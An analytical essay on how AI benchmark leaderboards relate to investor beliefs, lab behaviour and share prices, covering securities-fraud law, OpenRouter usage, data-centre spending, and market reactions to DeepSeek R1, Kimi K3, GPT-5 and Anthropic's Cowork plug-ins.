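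A strong unreleased model may be worth little to shareholders if the lab is holding it back because it costs too much to run or isn't safe to sell. Investors in a private round can ask for a demonstration and try to find out why the model is unreleased. Once a lab lists its shares, US disclosure rules generally stop it from giving important information to only some investors, so large investors may learn less about coming models than before.

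### When a claim about performance becomes fraud

US law has no special rule for benchmarks, but a general rule, 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements about anything material when selling shares, whether in a private funding round or on the stock market. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue under this rule have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The standard for a registration statement is stricter, because people who bought the shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them.

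A claim to have "the world's best AI" is usually too vague to sue over, but a court could check a specific claim such as "first on Arena on 1 October". Even if literally true, the specific claim could mislead, for instance if the company didn't disclose that the rank belonged to a version of the model it didn't sell.

Proving that the rank mattered would be harder. Investors who bring such cases usually rely on an event study to show that the false statement affected the share price. Researchers have not separated the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its release, so a company could argue that the rank never affected the price.

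The closest prosecution involves an allegedly invented performance figure. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $40 million. They allege that he claimed Nate's AI completed over 90% of purchases without human help, when the true rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were completing them. A lab that tests 20 variants and reports the best score is in a very different position, because one of the variants did achieve that score.

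Buyers of computers with Intel's Pentium 4 chip sued the company, accusing it of manipulating benchmark tests to make the chip look faster. Intel denied this and settled in 2014, offering many of the buyers $15 each.

### Does a better rank bring more sales?

If customers follow leaderboards, the effect should be easiest to see on OpenRouter, where they can switch models without changing services. Borri and colleagues report that the average account there uses more than five models and that 70% of users buy from at least two providers.

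A model's leaderboard rank affects its sales less when customers use several models. A company might send its hardest programming work to the top-ranked model and everything else to a cheap open-weight one. If another model then took the top rank, it might take over only the hardest tasks.

Habit further weakens the link between rank and sales. An earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), found that some groups of early users stay with a model long after newer ones appear. It also found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That comparison understates how much customers care about price, because better models tend to cost more. Comparing ranks with sales likewise understates how much they care about rank, since top-ranked models are often expensive.

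New releases seem to change what people use. Borri and colleagues cite research on the coding platform Cursor in which the use of AI agents rose sharply after model releases. Researchers could isolate the effect of rank by looking at OpenRouter traffic in the days after an index revision.

Anthropic's third quarter is a counterexample to the idea that the top-ranked lab pulls away. Claude models won Polymarket's contract in all three months, yet Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed:

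| Quarter (2026) | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth of 47% in three months is still exceptionally fast, and no company could sustain 144% for long, but revenue also grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practice. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. PitchBook had cited Opus 4.8's benchmark lead as evidence of Anthropic's strength.

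Mowshowitz also mentions that usage may dip in summer, and Anthropic may have been short of computing power. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing commitments in the quarter. If it couldn't serve more customers, ranking higher would not have made it grow faster.

Moonshot is the opposite case. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between June and August after K3 came out, though it was competing mainly as a cheaper, open-weight alternative. In both cases, sales followed something that customers noticed in use and that the overall ranking reflected poorly.

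### How Meta and OpenAI responded to rivals

Labs may respond to rankings more strongly than their customers do. In June 2025, about two months after launching Llama 4, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new superintelligence lab. Meta also offered researchers at rival labs pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Bloomberg reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was frustrated with Llama 4's quality and the response to it.

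Developers' disappointment with the version of Llama 4 they could download is a better explanation than a low launch rank. Rank can't have been the cause, because Arena had listed the experimental version in second place. The deal also made Meta part-owner of a company that builds benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, HLE-Diamond, is part of the Intelligence Index and so affects how Meta's models rank.

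Meta's capital spending, which includes data centres, rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. Meta had already planned at least $21 billion of that $33 billion increase before it launched Llama 4, since Zuckerberg announced plans in January 2025 to spend $60 billion to $65 billion. That planned spending should not be counted as a cost of Llama 4's failure.

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 was more directly about rankings. At the start of December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents to focus on improving ChatGPT. One priority was to make people prefer OpenAI's models to competitors', including in public rankings such as Arena.

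Altman had other reasons to worry. Google's Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users by October, and OpenAI could have lost customers to it regardless of Arena's rankings. In the memo, Altman also told staff that a model due out the following week was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, which investors reading the leaderboards that day had no way to know.

### What data-centre spending implies about growth

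Building data centres costs far more than redirecting staff for a few weeks. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investments in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. As of June 2026, forecasts for the year came to about $755 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to pay off.

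1. They treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace equipment that wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it.
2. They add up the spending from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. This includes their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.
3. They work out how much larger a stock of equipment that money could build and maintain. If the companies multiply their equipment by m in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three, they spend

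620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452.

Solving this gives m ≈ 2.7. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7. With a smaller rise, the investments would lose money.

The result depends heavily on the 2027 estimate, which is 44% of the total. The same calculation for 2024 to 2026 alone gives a factor of about 2.0. But some of the 2022 spending went to things like Amazon's warehouses, so counting only AI equipment would make the starting stock smaller and the implied rise larger.

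Wachter and Wachter stress that they measure what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. Competition could also inflate the total, because five companies might each build enough to win most of the same market. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity rise ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending.

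Their growth forecasts are much less certain. If AI productivity stays at its new level, the US economy grows by an extra 5 percentage points in total by 2030. If it makes two more jumps of the same size, the economy grows by an extra 58 points. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so we can't infer from the spending data how likely the 58-point outcome is.

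The model also implies that safe interest rates should be about half a percentage point higher, but Treasury yields have tended to fall around releases of closed AI models. Although the reaction of yields to a release differs from their long-run level, the bond market offers little support for the beliefs that Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending.

### Are companies building for rank or for demand?

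Oracle has the highest implied productivity rise of the five companies. It builds data centres for other companies and has no frontier model of its own on any leaderboard, so a desire to rank first can't be its direct motive.

The estimates for 2027 also rest mostly on contracts and customers. Amazon's estimate includes computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet's includes agreements to supply its TPU chips. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Some of those leases won't begin until 2031, whereas the leader on Arena can change in a few days. Meta is the exception. Its estimate reflects its plan to keep increasing investment alongside its superintelligence lab, so competitive standing could well play a larger part.

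Contracted demand still depends partly on model quality, because some of the largest customers are the labs. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled, and $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, so it has to keep growing to cover the $69.8 billion and pay its staff. If Anthropic's customers came to prefer another lab's models, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could lose some of the demand they are building for, even if another lab eventually rented the same chips.

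## Why DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 moved markets differently

Two Chinese AI models have set off steep falls in share prices around the world. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both scored close to the best American models on benchmarks, so an investor who looked only at those scores might have expected the two releases to hurt the same companies.

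*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) found that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% after each release, but different companies took the heaviest losses. Nvidia fell 17.0% after R1 but only 4.6% after K3, when the biggest losers were two other Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax.

### R1's scores and price

R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores for both models:

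| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have run the tests differently. R1's lead on AIME was less than a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem exam. The models were about level in maths, but o1 was clearly better at recalling facts and editing code.

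R1's price stood out more than its scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. R1 was also open-weight, so any company with enough chips could sell access to it. Competition among them would keep the price close to the cost of renting the chips.

### What the $5.576 million left out

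The other number that worried investors was the reported training cost of $5.576 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, the earlier model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The report says this cost leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only chip time. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. According to Taboga, that figure came out in September 2025, so investors in January had no official cost for R1 itself.

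Within days, other researchers were giving much larger figures for DeepSeek's spending. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported an estimate by SemiAnalysis that the company had spent $1.6 billion on hardware and had 50,000 Nvidia chips. This is compatible with the reported training cost of $5.576 million, because DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips, roughly 4% of the estimated fleet. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the training cost.

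Comparing $5.576 million with an American lab's whole budget was therefore a mistake, but V3 was still cheap for a single training run. The Stanford AI Index estimates that the computing for GPT-4 cost about $79 million (14 times V3's figure) and for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B about $170 million (30 times). GPT-4 was almost two years older than V3, and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so DeepSeek's own methods explain only part of the cost difference between GPT-4 and V3.

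### The week before the fall

Investors had most of this information well before they sold. The dates below come from DeepSeek's papers, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and a Reuters report by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3's training cost |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
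| Wednesday 22 January | US AI shares rally on Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres |
| Thursday 23 January | R1 is third overall on Arena |
| Friday 24 January | R1 shares first place on Arena's table with style control |
| Sunday 26 January | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" |
| Monday 27 January | DeepSeek's app has passed ChatGPT in Apple's app store; Nvidia falls 17% |

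US stock markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January and then traded for four full days before the fall. AI shares rallied at first, though they should have dropped on the 21st or 22nd if R1's benchmark scores had been enough to change investors' minds about chips.

The Arena rank is harder to rule out as a cause, because it appeared only one or two trading days before the fall. It was also a surprise, since forecasters on RAND's site had put the chance of a Chinese model reaching Arena's top three within a year at 30%. But traders could have acted on the rank on Thursday, and Nvidia's record loss didn't come until Monday. The rank may have added to the excitement over the weekend, but the app's success and the press coverage fit the timing better.

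The news spread slowly, judging by posts on the social network Bluesky. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) followed 17 groups of users, six interested in AI and eleven from academic fields. After the release on 20 January, posts about DeepSeek rose slightly in the groups closest to AI practice, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. In groups further from the subject, the number of posts about DeepSeek changed little until the 27th.

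In most groups with enough data, activity peaked about a day and a half after the start of the 27th. By then the stock market fall was a big story, so we can't tell from the peak whether public attention caused the fall or followed it. The first few days are more informative. People likely to read benchmark tables had begun discussing R1 within the week, before share prices had reacted much.

Good scores probably still mattered, because few investors would have worried about a cheap model that performed badly. The delay suggests that the scores were necessary for the fall but that something else triggered it.

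### K3 was a more expensive kind of rival

K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index when it was released. The table's cost figures come from Taboga, and its scores come from Taboga and Financial News (2026). The scores predate the Index's October revision.

| Model | Index score | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the whole Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $50 | $5,631 |
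| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $15 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $6 | $640 |

K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needed more tokens to finish a task. It produced about 130 million tokens on the Index tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. As a result, running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also ran at less than half the speed of either model ranked above it.

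K3 was expensive by Chinese standards. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* puts its blended price for input and output tokens at $2.30 per million, a record for a Chinese model, compared with $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Some coverage overstated K3's rank. Gordon (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Arena had rated K3 the best model available. HDFC Sky, an Indian broker, reported more narrowly that Arena had ranked K3 first for building web interfaces. Anthropic ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard at the end of July.

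Share prices reacted to K3 almost at once. On Friday 17 July, the day after the launch, the main indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6% and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). Artificial Analysis published K3's third-place ranking the same day, so we can't use daily prices to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the release.

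Investors may have moved faster because they remembered R1. K3 also arrived earlier than expected. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese lab would need another six months to come as close as K3 did. By contrast, DeepSeek's V4 shook markets less than R1 when it came out in April, although it cost only $0.87 per million output tokens and could run on Chinese chips. By then, investors had already seen cheap Chinese models.

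### Who lost money

Taboga measured each price change from the closing price on the first date to the closing price on the last, so the R1 column covers one trading day and the K3 column covers two.

| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
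| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The matching falls in the S&P 500 are partly a coincidence. Nvidia made up between 6% and 7% of the index in January 2025, so its fall alone accounted for about 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points the index lost. In July 2026, Nvidia fell 4.6%, which would have taken less than 0.4 percentage points off the index even if the company had grown to 8% of it. Most of the second fall must have come from other companies.

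### Fewer chips or more competitors?

Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about the demand for chips and K3 was news about competition between labs.

The demand for computing is roughly the number of tasks people give to AI multiplied by the computing each task needs. If DeepSeek's methods cut the computing per task to a tenth, total demand would fall unless people ran at least ten times as many tasks. Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January apparently expected use to grow too little to offset the savings.

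That day's price moves fit this explanation well. Chip sellers fell sharply, while Meta and Amazon, which buy chips in huge quantities, rose slightly. Carew and colleagues report that the power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy fell 28.3% and 20.8%. Neither competes with DeepSeek, so the obvious reason to sell them was that cheaper AI might use less electricity. But utilities had also rallied strongly on hopes for AI, so some of the selling may have come from investors protecting recent gains.

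Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training. The main news about K3 was that another lab could offer a model near the frontier, at a price not far below what leading labs charged. This directly threatened Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. The Standard reports that Goldman Sachs attributed the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead.

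The contrast between the two episodes is weaker than the table suggests. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025, so nobody knows how far R1 would have pushed their shares down. Companies that were listed both times offer the best comparison, and the clearest difference among them is that Nvidia lost much less after K3 than after R1.

Investors also worried about chips in July, fearing that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The chip index lost about 10% that week. This fear had less basis than in 2025, because running K3 well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack, according to an analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*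 (Ji and Pedone, 2026). Chinese chipmakers' shares rose after the launch. SMIC, the largest, gained as much as 5.4% on the Monday because investors expected rival labs to spend more on computing, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

### Companies with more to sell than a model

Alibaba and Tencent develop AI models too, but they lost only 0.7% and 1.3% after K3. Taboga argues that assets beyond the model protect such companies, such as cloud computing, software, security guarantees and existing customer relationships. Someone who downloads K3's weights gets none of these. Taboga concludes that investors should pay less attention to leaderboard ranks, which change every few weeks, and more to which companies own these assets.

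The share prices are a weak test of this idea. Alibaba and Tencent earn most of their money outside AI models, so a new rival would barely affect their profits even if their other businesses did nothing to help them sell AI. Zhipu has few other sources of income. Alphabet doesn't fit Taboga's argument well, because it has as many of these assets as any company in the table, yet its shares fell more than Nvidia's in July.

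Private labs would be a better test, and futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI trade on some cryptocurrency exchanges. These let traders bet on a lab before its shares are publicly available. After K3, the Anthropic contract fell 1.8% and the OpenAI contract fell 5.0%, much less than Zhipu or MiniMax. This is consistent with Taboga's argument, but he warns that the contracts may be thinly traded and that the people who trade them may not be typical investors.

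An analyst at the trading firm IG gave a very different estimate in the same days, saying that K3 had reduced valuation estimates for the two labs by $314 billion. That would be more than 15% of their combined valuation at the end of May. The analyst may have used different contracts or a longer period. Until these estimates agree better, they are weak evidence of K3's effect on either lab.

### Other news in the same days

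Taboga doesn't treat any of these price changes as an estimate of the models' effect. Both periods fell in an earnings season. In July, investors were already selling chip shares, and the war between the US and Iran had escalated again. Other news could also have pushed prices up and hidden part of a model's effect, so the losses aren't a reliable upper limit on that effect.

Part of Zhipu's two-day loss of 35.1% may have had nothing to do with K3, because some of it may have come before the launch. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu fell 28.49% on Friday 17 July, so its shares must have fallen about 9% on Thursday. Some reports date K3's launch to Friday, and even a Thursday launch may have come after trading closed in Hong Kong. Alphabet's shares had also dropped 4% on Thursday, more than half of their loss for the period.

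A rough adjustment for the general market makes Nvidia's two losses look even more different. If Nvidia has a β of 2 against the S&P 500 and an α of zero, its abnormal return was −14.0% after R1 and −1.6% after K3. If its abnormal returns normally vary by 2.5% a day, chance can't plausibly explain the first figure, but the second is an ordinary two-day move. The adjustment may remove too much, since the models could have caused the fall in the market as a whole.

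Zhipu's fall is harder to interpret, because its shares had already risen about 30% on three separate days that year. Still, Zhipu, MiniMax and SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, all fell heavily on the same Friday, and K3 is the most obvious link between them.

### Demand for chips after R1

The fears about chip demand in January 2025 turned out to be wrong, at least over the next year. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, 86% more than the $44 billion it had made a year earlier. Four days after the fall, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) already reported that prices for Nvidia's H100 chips were soaring.

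Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper AI made new uses worthwhile. Reasoning models and agents also need many more tokens per task than a simple chatbot does. Taboga's estimates of weekly traffic on OpenRouter show how quickly use grew:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from four US labs (trillion tokens) | Share of the four labs |
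|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold in 18 months, while their share fell from 64% to 23%. Nearly all of that loss came in 2026. A year after R1, they still had 62%, so R1 doesn't seem to have taken much of the market from them directly.

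The 23% also understates the four labs' share of spending. Taboga cites a study of 2025 data in which closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. If that ratio still held in July 2026, the four labs would have received about 64% of spending on OpenRouter. OpenRouter covers only a small part of AI use, but other figures also show that the leading labs kept growing. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) reported on 1 May that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to over $44 billion since the start of the year.

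These figures can't show whether Nvidia would have sold even more chips without DeepSeek's cost savings. But demand grew, so investors who sold their shares because they expected it to shrink were wrong.

### Which investors were wrong, and when?

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value on 27 January. If that figure justified the fall, Nvidia's shares had been overpriced for a month; otherwise, the fall left them underpriced. Investors may also have been right to doubt an unknown lab's figures until many people had tried R1 and found that it worked. In that case the delay was reasonable, even if investors then drew an unreasonable conclusion about chips.

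Nvidia's later revenue suggests that the main error was the selling on 27 January, but it doesn't prove that the earlier price was right. Carew and colleagues put the share price at 56 times earnings, so investors were already counting on years of fast growth. To judge the sellers, one would need to know how much revenue they expected before R1 and how far they cut their forecasts because of it.

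Some investors thought at the time that the fall was an overreaction, including Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at a firm that owned almost a million Nvidia shares. He argued that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs and so didn't threaten the chips in data centres. His conclusion has held up better than his argument, since the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs data-centre chips to run.

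Zhipu's shares were probably overpriced before they fell. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July and that the company, which had revenue of $106 million the year before, was at times worth HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). That is about 1,200 times revenue. Only rapid growth over many years could justify such a price, and K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about a month after GLM-5.2 was released. Investors had either expected Zhipu's lead to last much longer or bought because the price was rising.

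Zhipu's shares were still expensive after the fall. They closed at HK$1,107 on 17 July, nearly three times their price after the February jump that followed GLM-5's release. The company was worth about HK$515 billion, or roughly 620 times its 2025 revenue. If investors had been too optimistic about Zhipu, that week's fall may have corrected only part of the error.

It is less clear whether the people who sold chip shares in July were wrong. Taboga's revenue figures for Nvidia end in April 2026, before K3 came out. The first evidence pointed towards more demand for computing. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough capacity to serve them.

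## How wrong beliefs about capability lead to price corrections

AI share prices can fall for many reasons. A fall is a correction only if it undoes an earlier valuation error, so anyone who calls it a correction should be able to identify the error. Leaderboards can cause such errors because a score that overstates a model's capability can lead even careful investors to expect too much.

### How a biased score shifts a belief

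Suppose an investor has a rough idea of how capable a model is and then sees its score on a leaderboard. The standard rule for combining the two, from Bayesian statistics, is

new estimate = prior belief + k × (score − prior belief),

where

k = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

The variances are the squares of the typical errors in the prior belief and in the score. If the prior belief is typically off by 10 points and the score by 5, k is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. The investor should then move 80% of the way from the prior belief to the score.

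Suppose the score is also 5 points too high, perhaps because the lab tuned its model to the test, and the investor doesn't know this. The new estimate will be 4 points (0.8 × 5) higher than it would be with an unbiased score. In general, an unnoticed bias of b adds an error of k × b to the estimate.

Looking at more leaderboards doesn't help if they all share the bias. Averaging reduces the random noise, so the investor gives the average more weight, and more of the bias gets through:

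| Leaderboards averaged | k | Error from the bias | Error the investor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 0.99 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |

After averaging 25 leaderboards, the investor expects to be off by about one point but is off by about five. Averaging would reduce the error if the leaderboards' biases were unrelated, but if labs train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks have in common, many scores will be too high at once.

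An investor who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction can treat it as extra noise. If biases of 5 points either way are typical, k falls to 100 / (100 + 25 + 25), or 0.67, and the error from a single leaderboard falls to 3.3 points.

The error shrinks as better evidence arrives, such as sales figures. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) uses a continuous version of the same rule, in which a mistaken belief of size x₀ shrinks to x₀ / (1 + h₀t) after time t, where h₀ is the weight investors initially give to new evidence. In the one-leaderboard example, if each quarter brings one unbiased piece of evidence with a typical error of 5 points, the 4-point error falls to 2.2 points after one quarter and 0.8 after five.

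Share prices often fall suddenly. One reason is that evidence about sales arrives all at once, when companies report their results or announce a product. Another is that investors who expect others to sell want to sell first, and those who bought with borrowed money may be forced to sell.

### Capability, sales and who earns the money

To value an AI company, an investor has to estimate what AI can do, how much customers will pay for it, and how much of that money the company will keep. Errors in these estimates multiply, so an investor who overestimates each by 20% will overvalue the company by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73).

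An investor can also be right about capability and still lose money. Investors who sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek R1 came out misjudged the demand for chips. Those who had bid up Zhipu's shares before Kimi K3 came out probably misjudged how long Zhipu could keep its lead.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, shows how far off beliefs about sales could be. He calculated the yearly revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would each need in ten years to justify their valuations in recent funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. The required revenue depends on the yearly return investors demand (the discount rate) and the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, including new data centres (the margin).

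| Discount rate | Eventual cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion |

Even in the last row, the two labs together would need about as much revenue as Amazon had in 2025. In the first row, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. A benchmark score is little help in choosing between the rows. Current sales are little help either, because doubling the labs' starting revenue lowers the revenue needed in the first row by only 2% to 3%.

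Peterson also explains why a lab might earn little from a very capable model. If a model helps to discover a drug, the lab might receive royalties, or it might receive only its usual usage fee while the drug company keeps the rest. The companies that own factories or distribution networks often take much of the profit from a new technology. Peterson doesn't claim to know what investors expected when they agreed to these valuations. Some may have been counting on income from drugs or robotics as well as from selling access to models.

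### A test for calling a fall a correction

After almost any fall, someone can think of a mistaken belief that would explain it. Four conditions make the explanation harder to invent afterwards:

1. Investors held an identifiable belief before the fall. Analysts' forecasts or press reports from the time should show it.
2. News contradicted that belief shortly before the fall.
3. The losses were largest at the companies whose value depended on the belief.
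4. The price did not quickly recover. If it did, investors probably decided that they had been right the first time.

A price fall that meets all four conditions could still have another cause, particularly if other news came out on the same days, as Taboga warned about both Chinese releases. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that the new price is right. Investors may replace one mistaken belief with another, and only later results can show whether they did.

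### August 2025: disappointment that didn't last

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. For two years, many people had expected it to be a huge step forward. It immediately ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard, but many users were disappointed, and some demanded the older GPT-4o back. A week later, Sam Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI.

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The press reported on it on 18 August. The next day the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5%, and Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies, more than 9%.

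Many people described this correction as investors realizing AI's limits. GPT-5 is a poor explanation, because the Nasdaq set several records in the week after its release. A delayed reaction is possible, since investors took a week to react to DeepSeek R1. But a delay is less likely for GPT-5, because it reached hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users almost at once and its reception was front-page news within days.

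The MIT report fits the timing better, but it was about whether companies profit from AI, so any belief it corrected would have been about sales rather than capability. It was also weak evidence. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders, and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, but headlines said that 95% of pilots had failed.

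The companies that lost value were roughly those for which the belief mattered, such as Palantir, which depends on organisations getting value from AI software. But Palantir's shares were also extremely expensive, and a well-known short seller had just criticised them.

The main reason not to call this fall a correction is that prices recovered. On 22 August Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, hinted at lower interest rates, and the Nasdaq rose 1.9%. By 28 August the index was above its level before the fall, though Palantir's share price took about a month to recover.

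Later results also counted against the investors who sold. Peterson reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from just over $5 billion in August 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so customers were willing to pay. This doesn't refute the MIT report, which was about whether customers were making money from AI, because some of them may have spent heavily without a return. METR's time horizons also kept growing quickly after GPT-5, so anyone who took its release as a sign of stalling progress was wrong.

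### Software shares in early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* describes one for lawyers that reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts confidentiality agreements. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell software and data to professionals fell sharply. LegalZoom lost nearly 20%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost between 15% and 18%, depending on the report. The Nasdaq-100 fell only 1.6%.

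This episode meets the test much better. The earlier belief is easy to identify, because traders and analysts told Reuters that investors had once seen data and professional services companies as major beneficiaries of AI (*Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026). The losses were also concentrated where that belief mattered.

On 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from companies such as Salesforce, Intuit and Docusign instead of bypassing them. Software shares jumped but didn't recover their earlier losses, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

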